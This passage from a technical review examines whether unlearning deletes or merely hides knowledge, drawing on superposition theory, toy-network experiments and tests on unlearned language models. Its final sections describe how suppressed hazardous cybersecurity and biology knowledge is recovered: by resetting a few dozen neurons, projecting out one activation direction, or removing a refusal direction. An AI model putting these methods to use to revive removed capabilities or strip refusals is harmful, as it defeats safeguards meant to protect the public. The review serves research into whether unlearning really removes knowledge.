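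Other evidence for readable neurons is independent of Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as features learned with a separate tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the stream. They read a neuron's output using a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) that brings out the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

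One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the output matters. It fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" in both cases, although the subjects are unrelated. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

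Facts were less localized, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got one wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Tammsoo's birthplace, for example, might depend on some neurons that favour Estonian places, others that favour university towns and a few that respond to his name. Each of these neurons may have a clear meaning, so this isn't superposition.

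### What clean neurons would leave open

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two features lie at right angles to each other, each at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't overlap, and a weighted sum of the neurons' activations separates them exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of the features, not the behaviour of neurons, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction.

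Neurons can also have one clear meaning each while their directions in the residual stream overlap. Each layer of the largest Gemma 3 model has 21,504 neurons, which write into a stream of 5,376 dimensions. If every neuron had one clear meaning, there would be four times as many meanings as dimensions, so their directions could not all be at right angles to one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes roughly this position for models near full capacity. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

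Cammarata's evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that lack of room causes neurons to mix unrelated features, but a much weaker reason to doubt that directions overlap in the residual stream. The difference matters to someone looking for hidden knowledge, because anyone with the model's weights can read every neuron's activation directly and needs a decoder only for features that don't correspond to neurons.

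Sparsity is harder to establish than overlap. The largest Gemma 3 model has 286,000 active neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. If each neuron counted as one feature, the formula k log(m/k), with its unknown constant set to one, would require about 7,100 dimensions, more than the stream has. But the true features may be broader than neurons, with hundreds of neurons serving each feature, in which case far fewer would be active. Nobody has measured how many features are active, so it remains an assumption that real features are sparse enough for recovery.

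### Learning the directions

Nobody knows A, the grid of feature directions, for a language model, so anyone who wants to decode the model's activations must first learn A from its activations on many texts. If the three arrows in the earlier example were hidden, we could still find their directions this way, provided that each text activated only one feature and values were never negative. The activations would then fall on three rays from the centre, one along each arrow. Each text would show only one ray, so we would need to plot activations from enough texts to see all three.

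The plot doesn't show which ray means "born in Tartu". To label it, someone has to compare the texts that fall on it with those that don't. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) state more generally that, under suitable conditions, sparse coding recovers the features but not their order. They also tested whether activations add up as the theory requires. In an image model, the activations for an elephant plus those for a pink ball came close to the activations for a picture of both.

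The learner can't separate two features that always occur together. If every text about a novelist were also a question, the activations would fall on a single ray halfway between the arrows for those two features, and the learner would find one feature instead of two.

The usual tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a list of directions and describes each set of activations with only a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that these features were easier to interpret than directions from other methods. But autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can find different features, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into several narrower ones in a larger autoencoder. Both results weaken the claim that the features are already in the model.

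Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model's activations y equal Ax exactly, where the M columns of A are feature directions and x lists the feature values. At most K features are active at once, and none is negative. A satisfies the lower half of the restricted isometry property, so no nonzero sparse x produces a zero activation. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of K features richly enough. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary (a set of directions with its own sparse feature values) can reproduce the activations with fewer than K features active at once, and one with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active features on some input. Apart from reorderings, only the original dictionary has M directions and at most K features active at once. Peng and colleagues call its features atomic.

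They compare this to inventing words. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save effort by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to mention a tree on its own, they would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", so they would have been better off with "tree" and "sidewalk".

No body of text contains every combination of features, and no autoencoder is certain to be large enough. A second theorem therefore covers dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. If the sparsity is right and each feature sometimes appears in the data without each of the others, a near-optimal dictionary recovers the most common atomic features, and a larger one recovers more. Autoencoders of different sizes should then share many features, though not necessarily all.

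Peng and colleagues used autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features to test this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in all five larger sizes. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their features, while a standard method without sparsity produced at most 15% shared features, and usually none. Broad features that disappeared at medium sizes sometimes returned at larger ones, as the theory predicted.

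These results make it more plausible that stable directions exist. They don't show that a model uses those directions, or that the true list is complete. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

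Recovering a feature's direction is also different from recovering its values. Peng and colleagues count a direction as recovered if some learned direction is close enough to it, and values as recovered if some learned feature is active on nearly the same inputs as the true one. A tester could know the Tartu direction precisely and still misread individual texts because of interference. A learned feature could also be active on the right texts only because it tracks something that usually accompanies Tartu.

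Autoencoders find common features first, which is a problem for unlearning because the birthplace of one obscure novelist must be among the rarest. A tester can make the feature more common by collecting a lot of text about Tammsoo. But if unlearning stops the feature from becoming active on any of that text, no points will fall along its ray on the plot, and no amount of data will reveal it. The model may still have the weights that would produce it.

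### A fact is not an active feature

The largest gap in the argument is that the recovery theorems concern which features are active on one input, whereas Tammsoo's birthplace is stored as a connection in the weights that leads from a question about him to "Tartu". A model that was never trained on his profile can still have a feature for Tartu, a well-known town, and can activate it whenever a text mentions the place. Finding that feature therefore doesn't show that the model has stored anything about Tammsoo.

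A toy model makes the difference clearer. Let one layer store n facts. Give each question a direction uᵢ and each answer a direction vᵢ, all of length one, and set the weights to

$$W=v_1u_1^{\mathsf T}+v_2u_2^{\mathsf T}+\dots+v_nu_n^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each term turns its own question into its own answer and ignores anything at right angles to the question. If u₁ stands for "Where was Tammsoo born?" and v₁ for "Tartu", the layer's output is

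$$Wu_1=v_1+\sum_{i\ne 1}(u_i\cdot u_1)\,v_i .$$

The sum is interference from all the other facts. Suppose the directions are random, the layer has d = 4,096 dimensions and it stores n = 100,000 facts. The dot product of the output with v₁ is then about 1. For a wrong answer it is typically about √n/d, or 0.08, and the largest is around 0.35. "Tartu" therefore scores well above every wrong answer, even though the layer holds about 24 times as many facts as it has dimensions.

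Some of the recovery theory applies to language models. Facts can overlap in the weights as features do in the activations, and interference limits how many can fit. Whether a fact can be recovered after an edit depends on how large its remainder is compared with the noise, as with a shrunken column.

The guarantees don't carry over as easily. Suppose an engineer changes the earlier layers so that the question about Tammsoo no longer produces u₁. A perfect decoder applied to the later activations would correctly find that "Tartu" is not active. But W hasn't changed, so any prompt or further training that produces u₁ again would bring the answer back. Testing activations on one set of prompts therefore can't show that the fact is gone from the weights.

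To read the facts directly from W, someone would first need the directions of all the questions and answers, because W can be written as a sum of such terms in infinitely many ways. The same kind of mathematics might then apply, because nearly all possible links between people and towns are absent, which makes the list of links sparse. A real model also spreads the work over many layers and uses nonlinear steps, for which the recovery theorems give no guarantee. Capacity may also differ, since Shi and colleagues describe proofs that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network needs more width to compute all the answers than a layer needs to store them.

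Weights can also appear to encode facts that the model hasn't stored. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that even with a perfect list of features, the connections between them are in superposition because they pass through the narrow residual stream. Two features that never occur together can therefore have a strong connection that does nothing useful. A strong weight from "Tammsoo" to "Tartu" might be a stored fact or one of these useless connections. A tester would have to run the model and compare it with a reference model to tell which.

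### Survival with and without superposition

Suppose an engineer working on the toy layer estimates the direction u₁ slightly wrong, so that the estimate has a dot product of only 0.8 with the true direction. The engineer then removes the estimated direction from everything that enters the layer. The reading for "Tartu" falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. If later layers respond only to readings above one half, the model stops answering. The largest wrong reading also falls, to about 0.2, so anyone who ranks the possible answers still finds "Tartu" at the top.

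If the layer instead stores only a few facts, with all the question directions and all the answer directions at right angles, the same faulty edit still leaves a reading of 0.36. Without superposition there is no interference, so every wrong answer reads zero. Suppressed knowledge can therefore survive without superposition, and in this example it is easier to recover because there is no noise from overlapping facts.

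Superposition doesn't guarantee survival either. An engineer who knew both directions exactly could subtract the single term v₁u₁ᵀ from W. The layer would then favour "Tartu" no more than any other answer, although the other 99,999 facts would overlap just as before. (Removing v₁ from the layer's output would also hide the fact, but it would do the same to everyone else whose answer was Tartu.)

In a real model, the engineer would have to make the subtraction on every path from the fact to the answer. Shone and Dunlap's finding that facts run through many neurons may therefore matter more to whether a fact survives than the dispute over superposition does, because an edit that blocks one path can leave others. If Cammarata is right about neurons, those paths will be easier to trace, both for an engineer trying to remove them and for an attacker trying to restore them. *Returning to the Neuron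 Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) already uses neurons in this way to help show that most of the unlearning methods it tests appear to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

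## What happens to a feature when a small network is trained to suppress it?

It is hard to see what an unlearning method has done inside a large language model, because nobody can list the model's features or point to all the weights that hold one fact. Two studies from 2026 use networks small enough to check. In one, the researchers chose the features and could measure how strongly the network still represented each one. In the other, they could tell from a network's weights what it had learned.

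### Sixteen features in four dimensions

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained small networks to compress 16 feature values into four numbers and then reconstruct them. The encoder, the first half of the network, adds up the directions of the active features, as in y = Ax. For each feature, the decoder computes a weighted sum of the four numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and sets any negative result to zero. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a value between 0.2 and 1.

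The network is trained to stop outputting one feature, B, while still outputting the others, including feature A. The letters here name features, not the grid of directions. In 100 of the networks, the directions of A and B are exact opposites, so the two features push the four numbers in opposite directions along the same line.

The networks first learn to rebuild all 16 values. Training then continues with a penalty on B's output, and the loss becomes

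$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}(\hat x_i-x_i)^2+\hat x_B^2\right],$$

where xᵢ is the true value of feature i and x̂ᵢ is the network's output for it. In the main experiments the encoder stays fixed and only the decoder's weights and biases change. The four numbers therefore carry as much about B after suppression as before, by design, and the open question is how well the output hides it.

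The best possible solution would barely hide B. If the true value of B is t, the output that minimises the loss is t/17. A well-trained decoder can produce this output if B's decoder weights and bias are divided by 17, and multiplying them by 17 reverses the change. Actual training usually went further and pushed B's output to zero on almost every input. Once an output is zero everywhere, small changes to its weights no longer affect the loss, so training can't restore it.

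### Keeping A while deleting B

An engineer could instead edit the four numbers directly. In the earlier example with three arrows, projecting out one direction damaged the other two. Samanta and colleagues worked out the least damage a linear edit can do when it deletes one direction and preserves another.

Let u and v be the directions of A and B, both of length one, with dot product ρ. The edit P has to satisfy Pu = u and Pv = 0. Split u into a part along v and a part along s, a direction of length one at right angles to v:

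$$u=\rho v+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,s .$$

Applying P to both sides removes the v term and leaves u = √(1−ρ²) Ps. Since u has length one,

$$\lVert Ps\rVert=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}} .$$

So P stretches an activation along s by this factor, which is 2.3 when ρ is 0.9 and 7.1 when ρ is 0.99. The factor grows because two nearly parallel directions differ only by a small component, and the edit has to rebuild all of A from it. Anything else that lies along s grows too, including noise. *Beyond Bandlimited Sampling* (2008) describes this drawback of slanted projections in signal processing. If A and B lie on the same line, there is no such component, so no linear edit can keep one and delete the other.

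Accepting some damage to A is of limited help. For example, if ρ is 0.99 and the edit can stretch no vector by more than a factor of two, deleting B completely changes A by at least 72% of its length.

### LEACE and its guarantee

The best-known linear edit comes from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). It rests on a theorem that no linear predictor can detect a concept better than a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same with and without the concept. LEACE makes these averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the direction that correlates with the concept, and undoes the rescaling.

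The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose that after an edit, an activation is always 0 when B is absent, and is 1 or −1 with equal probability when B is present. Its average is 0 in both cases, so no weighted sum can detect B, but squaring the activation reveals B every time. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE. The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the edit, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*.

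Stronger edits exist, but their guarantees are weaker or depend on ideal conditions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover attributes such as gender after earlier nonlinear edits. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that their method would prevent any predictor from recovering the erased concept and preserve all other information if training reached perfect independence and perfect reconstruction, neither of which is guaranteed with a finite sample.

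Even independence from B may not be enough if the attacker knows something else about the input. He and colleagues give the example of an activation that records only whether exactly one of two features is present. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, the activation alone gives no information about either, but someone who knows whether one is present can use the activation to work out whether the other is.

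To compare edits, Samanta and colleagues measured detection with a score called AUROC. This is the probability that B's output is higher for a randomly chosen input that contains B than for a randomly chosen input that does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect detection gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means that the output tends to be higher when B is absent.

In 30 networks with A and B opposed, LEACE lowered the AUROC for B from 0.853 to 0.502. It also raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.044, slightly worse than the roughly 0.041 a network would get by always outputting zero. This doesn't contradict the LEACE theorem, which guarantees nothing about A. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) adds such a guarantee to LEACE, but its theorem excludes the case where the two directions coincide.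 Suppression training lowered the AUROC for B to 0.504 and left A's error unchanged.

### Restoring one bias

Training had hidden B without deleting it. In the 100 networks with opposed features, Samanta and colleagues recovered much of B by resetting a single number, its bias, to the value it had before suppression. This raised the average AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815.

The output was far from a working detector. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, it caught only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. However, detection was never very good in these networks. In the separate group of 30, AUROC was 0.853 before suppression and 0.820 with the bias restored. Restoring B's decoder weights without the bias gave only 0.557, so most of the loss in detection came from the change to the bias.

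As a made-up example, suppose that B's weighted sum rises by 0.5 for each unit of B and falls by 0.5 for each unit of A, and that suppression has lowered the bias from −0.1 to −0.8. The table gives the results for features with a value of 0.6. It also includes another patch that Samanta and colleagues tried, which takes the absolute value of the sum instead of setting negative sums to zero.

| Input | Sum plus lowered bias | Suppressed output | Absolute value | Bias restored |
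|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A only | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

The sums for the three inputs are still in the right order, but all three are below zero, so the output is the same for each. Restoring the bias raises the sum above zero only for the input with B. A bias adds the same amount to every sum, so it can reveal an order hidden by the cut-off at zero but can't correct a wrong order.

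### Tests on inputs without the target

The absolute-value patch makes B's output larger without making the network better at detecting B. A tester who looked only at inputs containing B would miss this. On those inputs, the mean squared error fell from 0.397 to 0.229 with absolute values and to 0.223 with the bias restored, so the two patches look about equally good.

On inputs without B, the error was 0.912 with the absolute-value patch and 0.0014 with the bias restored. In all 100 networks, the absolute-value patch gave a higher output for B when only A was present than when only B was present. Its average output was 0.766 when the input was empty, and its AUROC over mixed inputs was 0.159.

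Because this score is so far below chance, ranking the same inputs in reverse would give 1 − 0.159, or 0.841, which is better than restoring the bias achieved. The sums are nearly always negative, so reversing the order of their absolute values gives back the order of the sums themselves. Someone who can read the sum before the cut-off therefore doesn't need a patch. Restoring the bias, by contrast, requires a copy of the network saved before suppression, which an attacker may not have.

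Samanta and colleagues also raised an output bias in a small transformer they had trained to avoid one token, and the token's average probability rose from 0.0031 to 0.0035. They point out that raising a token's bias always raises its probability, regardless of what knowledge remains in the network, so the increase is not evidence of recovery.

Perfect recovery was impossible even in the small networks. Because A and B cancel, A alone at 0.3 produces the same four numbers as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3, so no decoder can give the right value of B in both cases.

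### Other networks

This kind of recovery does not require opposed directions. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment at 15 angles, from exactly opposite to perpendicular, and the restored bias gave an average AUROC of 0.81 or 0.82 at every angle. They also let networks learn their own encoders to see whether opposed directions arise without being imposed. A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 networks when they occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when they never occurred together.

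The patch worked less well in other designs. In 30 networks that had learned their own encoders, with no selection for opposed features, restoring the bias raised AUROC only from 0.540 to 0.658, compared with 0.795 before suppression. In networks with an extra trainable layer between the encoder and the output, restoring the bias brought AUROC to only 0.538. Restoring B's output weights as well brought it to 0.688, still below the original 0.787, because suppression had also changed the middle layer.

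Another version replaced the hard cut-off at zero with a smooth curve called GELU. Suppression then shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851, so the output still ranked inputs almost as well as before. A tester who checked only whether B's output exceeded some fixed level would have found no sign of the feature.

### When the encoder can change

So far the encoder has kept B's contribution intact. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same speed as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, about 1% of the original. Restoring the bias now gave an AUROC of 0.501, no better than guessing. The score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

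The effect depended on how fast the encoder trained relative to the decoder. The probe still scored 0.806 when the encoder trained at a hundredth of the decoder's speed, but only 0.528 at a tenth. Training the encoder without the penalty on B did not have the same effect. The probe scored 0.784, and B's direction was longer on average than at the start, though its length varied widely.

An experiment with three versions of further training suggests that the encoder drops B for some reason other than the obvious one, the penalty on B's output. All three versions started from the 30 suppressed networks and trained the encoder for another 5,000 steps.

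| What the loss covered | Length of B's direction | Linear probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 other outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 |
| The 15 other outputs, with B always set to zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 |

Training only the other outputs almost erased B's direction, although nothing in the loss mentioned B's output. When B was absent from the inputs, the encoder had no reason to change its direction, and the length stayed exactly the same. (The probe's score fell anyway, because the directions of the other features moved.)

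The reason is interference. Consider one of the other outputs, and suppose B adds cvξ to it, where v is the strength of B's contribution to the four numbers, c is how strongly this output responds to that contribution, and ξ is the value of B minus its average. If e is the error the output would have without B, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e+cv\xi)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[e^2]+2cv\,\mathbb{E}[e\,\xi]+c^2v^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2].$$

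The middle term is zero because B is independent of the other features and ξ averages zero. This leaves a penalty proportional to v², which training can reduce by making v smaller. If everything else stays fixed, v shrinks exponentially. Outputs that don't respond to B don't contribute to this shrinkage, since c is zero for them.

Keeping B has the same drawback in ordinary training, but it also improves B's own output. Suppression removes most of that benefit. Samanta and colleagues prove the general result only for a decoder whose response to B stays fixed. In the experiment everything changed at once, so the comparison in the table is stronger evidence than the theorem.

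Independence is also a strong assumption. If B helped predict other features, the middle term would not vanish and training might preserve part of B. Real facts often help predict other facts. Someone born in Tartu is more likely than most people to write in Estonian, so Tammsoo's birthplace could help a model predict text it should retain.

### What the linear probe missed

Samanta and colleagues also trained a more flexible predictor, which combines many small decision trees, on the same four numbers. After suppression with a trainable encoder had shrunk B's direction, this predictor still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931. A reference network with no direction for B would leave any such predictor at 0.5, because B is independent of everything else. By that comparison, some of B was still recoverable.

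Much of this residue probably comes from the artificial data, which is cleaner than real activations. In about a fifth of inputs, none of the other 15 features is present (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The four numbers are then exactly zero unless B is present, so even a tiny contribution from B reveals its presence. A predictor that used only these inputs and guessed on the rest would score about 0.68.

A test with noise fits this explanation. Samanta and colleagues added random noise a tenth as large as the four numbers typically were before suppression. In the suppressed networks, this lowered the tree-based predictor's score from 0.722 to 0.502, compared with a drop from 0.931 to only 0.915 in networks before suppression. B's direction had become small compared with the noise, as in the earlier example of the shrunken column.

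### Networks that store a formula

B is a property of the input, whereas a fact such as a birthplace connects a question to an answer. Networks that learn logical formulas come closer to learning such a connection. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas such as "(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or …". Each part in brackets is a clause, and the correct output is yes if all the variables in at least one clause are on.

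In one network with 16 inputs, 16 neurons and eight clauses, each clause had its own group of neurons. The variables in one clause, x₃ and x₁₁, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, and those in another, x₉ and x₁₃, had positive weights to neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. Each of these neurons had a negative bias, so it responded strongly only when enough of its inputs were on. Two variables from different clauses could share a neuron or two, but not enough to produce a high output, and other neurons pushed the output down for these false pairs.

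The network had twice as many neurons as clauses, so every clause could have had its own neuron. Training still produced overlapping groups of neurons. Adler and colleagues think this is because solutions with overlap far outnumber those without it.

Because of the groups, the weights show which variables are paired, without anyone having to run the network. Adler and colleagues matched each variable with the one whose pattern of weights was most similar, ignoring signs. When the network had enough training data to learn the formula well, this nearly always recovered all the pairs.

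### Erasing a clause

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used such networks to test unlearning, with each clause standing for one piece of knowledge. They tried gradient ascent on examples of the target clause, the task vector method, and distillation. The task vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original network. Distillation trains a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on examples that leave out the target.

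They chose the settings on a test case so that the network missed every example of the target clause but still recognised the other clauses. They then compared the weights that encode the clauses before and after unlearning, using cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance was at most 0.02 after gradient ascent or the task vector method, and about 1 after distillation. So the first two methods stopped the network from recognising the clause while barely changing the direction of its weights, although cosine distance would miss a change that shrank all the weights equally.

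Kodama and colleagues then fine-tuned the erased networks for up to 60 rounds and recorded how many rounds each took to recognise 80% of examples of the target clause. The table gives the median for formulas whose clauses share no variables.

| Erasure method | Trained on target clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs failed) |
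| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 17 | all failed | all failed |

The last column is the surprising one because the training data there contain no examples of the target clause. Recovery was even easier when clauses shared variables, with the share of failed runs falling to 17% for gradient ascent and to zero for the task vector method.

The distilled network is the closest thing here to a reference model. Training it on other clauses never revived the target clause when the clauses had no variables in common, and did so in 6% of runs when they shared variables. This suggests that recovery in the other networks drew on what erasure had left behind. The comparison is imperfect, because the distilled network learned the target clause from examples of it alone but not when they were mixed with examples of the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new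 weights don't easily accommodate another clause, so a network that learned new clauses more readily might have been a better comparison.

These recovery times measure only how often the network classifies examples of the target clause as positive, so a network whose output had risen on every input would also meet the criterion for recovery. The absolute-value patch illustrates this problem. Kodama and colleagues measured false positives but did not include them in the criterion.

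### The parallel fraction

Training on other clauses might revive the target by accident, if erasure had moved the weights so little that any small disturbance could undo it. Or it might reverse the erasure systematically, because the clauses rely on shared parts of the network. To tell these apart, Kodama and colleagues looked at the weights from the variables of one clause to one neuron. Let d₀ be the difference that erasure made to those weights, and d_f the difference that later fine-tuning made. They split d_f into a part parallel to d₀ and a part at right angles to it, and computed

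$$\text{parallel fraction}=\frac{\lVert d_f^{\parallel}\rVert}{\lVert d_f\rVert}.$$

If fine-tuning moved the weights in random directions, the fraction would average between 0.3 and 0.4 for clauses of four to eight variables. The fraction for the target clause averaged 0.98 to 1.00 after training on unrelated clauses. Kodama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning tends to restore the original weights and that random drift doesn't explain the recovery well.

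The parallel fraction may partly reflect the task, however. All the variables in a clause play the same role, so training tends to shift their weights by similar amounts, whether it erases or teaches the clause. Both changes would then lie close to the same line even if recovery had nothing to do with the earlier erasure. The formula also gives the same value for a step back towards the original weights as for a step further away. The clause returned without any examples of it, which is better evidence of reversal than the parallel fraction.

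### From small networks to language models

Training on retained material weakened B in the networks of Samanta and colleagues but revived the erased clause in those of Kodama and colleagues. The difference probably comes from the tasks. In the first study, each of the 16 features has its own output, which B can only disturb. In the second, the clauses all feed a single output, so training that raises it for some clauses can raise it for the target too. Both situations may occur in a language model. Further training could weaken an isolated fact but bring back one that relies on the same neurons as many retained facts. Only relearning experiments on language models can test this.

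Small networks can refute general rules, since one counterexample is enough. Neither a silent output nor a linear probe at chance proves that knowledge is gone, and a stronger output doesn't prove that it is back. But the effect sizes don't carry over. The bias patch lost most of its effect when Samanta and colleagues added one layer, and they say their study doesn't establish that unlearning works the same way in language models.

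*Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to larger networks, testing 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. It uses sparse autoencoders to find the features of the forgotten class, puts their original values back into the unlearned network's activations, and checks whether the network recognises the class again. If it does, the later layers can still use those features. Because the tester supplies the features from the original network, the test can't show whether the unlearned network's earlier layers still produce them.

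Both small-network studies also treat unlearning as removal. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) describes a minimal model in which removal can't be enough. A network trained on the full data relies on a simple shortcut, but training without a small group of examples favours a more complex feature that the full network never learned. Removing every trace of those examples from the full network would therefore still not produce the network that results from training without them.

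## What can be recovered from an unlearned model without further training?

Someone who holds the weights of an unlearned model can look for the missing knowledge without further training by reading the model's activations, setting some of its neurons back to their old values or storing its weights less precisely. Someone who can only type questions can still vary them. Recovery by any of these methods is better evidence that the knowledge survived than recovery after retraining, because retraining can teach the model the facts again. But the tester can supply the answer by accident, and several published tests don't rule this out.

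### Ranking answers instead of choosing letters

In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined public checkpoints (saved copies of models) unlearned on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They wanted to know how each family of methods lowers the WMDP-cyber score and whether the facts remain. 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, reports the figures in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

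Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on the usual multiple-choice questions with lettered answers. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Besides knowing the fact, a model answering a lettered question has to read four options, pick one and convert it into a letter, and unlearning can break any of these steps. Ranking the answers requires less, but a model may be able to do it without the relevant knowledge. The right answer may read more naturally after the question than the wrong ones do, and then even a model that had never seen any text on hacking would rank it first. The result therefore shows that unlearning left most of the ranking intact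 in those 14 models, but not how much of the ranking had depended on hazardous knowledge.

### Repairing a few neurons or one direction

Restoring a small number of neurons gives stronger evidence. In several models, Shone and Dunlap reset a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

Like restoring the bias in the small networks, this repair needs a copy of the original model, and restoring the neurons might also restore the facts. That seems unlikely for more than a few facts, because a few dozen neurons could hardly hold the answers to a long list of questions. According to 新智元, for 15 of the 18 facts tested in the first part of their work, Shone and Dunlap had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model lose a single fact. The same experiments also suggest what real loss looks like. When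 Shone and Dunlap interfered with the neurons that supported the authorship of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. It had lost the fact and chose another Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues.

Shone and Dunlap describe two ways in which unlearning hides knowledge. One resembles a backdoor, a hidden response that a particular kind of input sets off. In this case, cybersecurity text sets off a disturbance that spreads through the model's later computation. The methods that look most successful on the multiple-choice test with lettered answers work this way.

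Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) and TAR (a method meant to withstand later fine-tuning) work the other way, by blocking the answer near the output. The right answer seems to be ready about halfway through the layers, and the last layers then suppress it. Training had increased the activations of a group of neurons that were already active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50, or several hundred for TAR.

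Shone and Dunlap also found that unlearning shifts a model's activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, projecting out that direction raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is their most convincing result because the edit is the same for every question. It can't supply the correct option for each one, so that information must come from the rest of the activations.

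Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already recovered most of the supposedly unlearned hazardous capabilities by removing specific directions from the activations. This makes sense for a method like RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards one random point.

The direction usually isn't the one that makes a model refuse. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tested whether refusal hides the forgotten knowledge in checkpoints from six unlearning methods, all applied to the biology part of WMDP. It found a clean refusal direction in only one checkpoint, from a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but this doesn't by itself show that knowledge was recovered, because a model that stops refusing may still answer wrongly. Finding the direction in only one checkpoint suggests that a repair that works on one unlearned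 model may fail on another because the direction it targets is absent.

### Features that no longer match the classifier

Unlearning may change little inside a network that sorts inputs into classes. Such a network turns an input into a list of features, and a final set of weighted sums, the classifier, uses them to give each class a score. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that many leading unlearning methods appear to work mainly because the classifier no longer matches the features. The features still separated the classes well, and a new linear probe trained on them came close to the network's accuracy before unlearning.

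They also showed that changing only the classifier can reduce accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero while preserving accuracy on the other classes. The argument depends on neural collapse, a state that networks often approach late in training, in which all inputs from one class have nearly the same features and the classes lie as far apart as possible.

With three classes, that arrangement is again the three arrows at 120 degrees. If the classifier scores each class by the dot product of a picture's features with that class's arrow, a picture from class 3 scores −½, −½ and 1, and the network predicts class 3. Reversing the signs of the weights for class 3 changes these scores to −½, −½ and −1, so the network no longer predicts class 3. A picture from class 1 now scores 1, −½ and ½, so the network still predicts class 1, and it still classifies pictures from class 2 correctly too.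 Accuracy falls to zero on the forgotten class and stays perfect on the others, although the features of every picture are unchanged.

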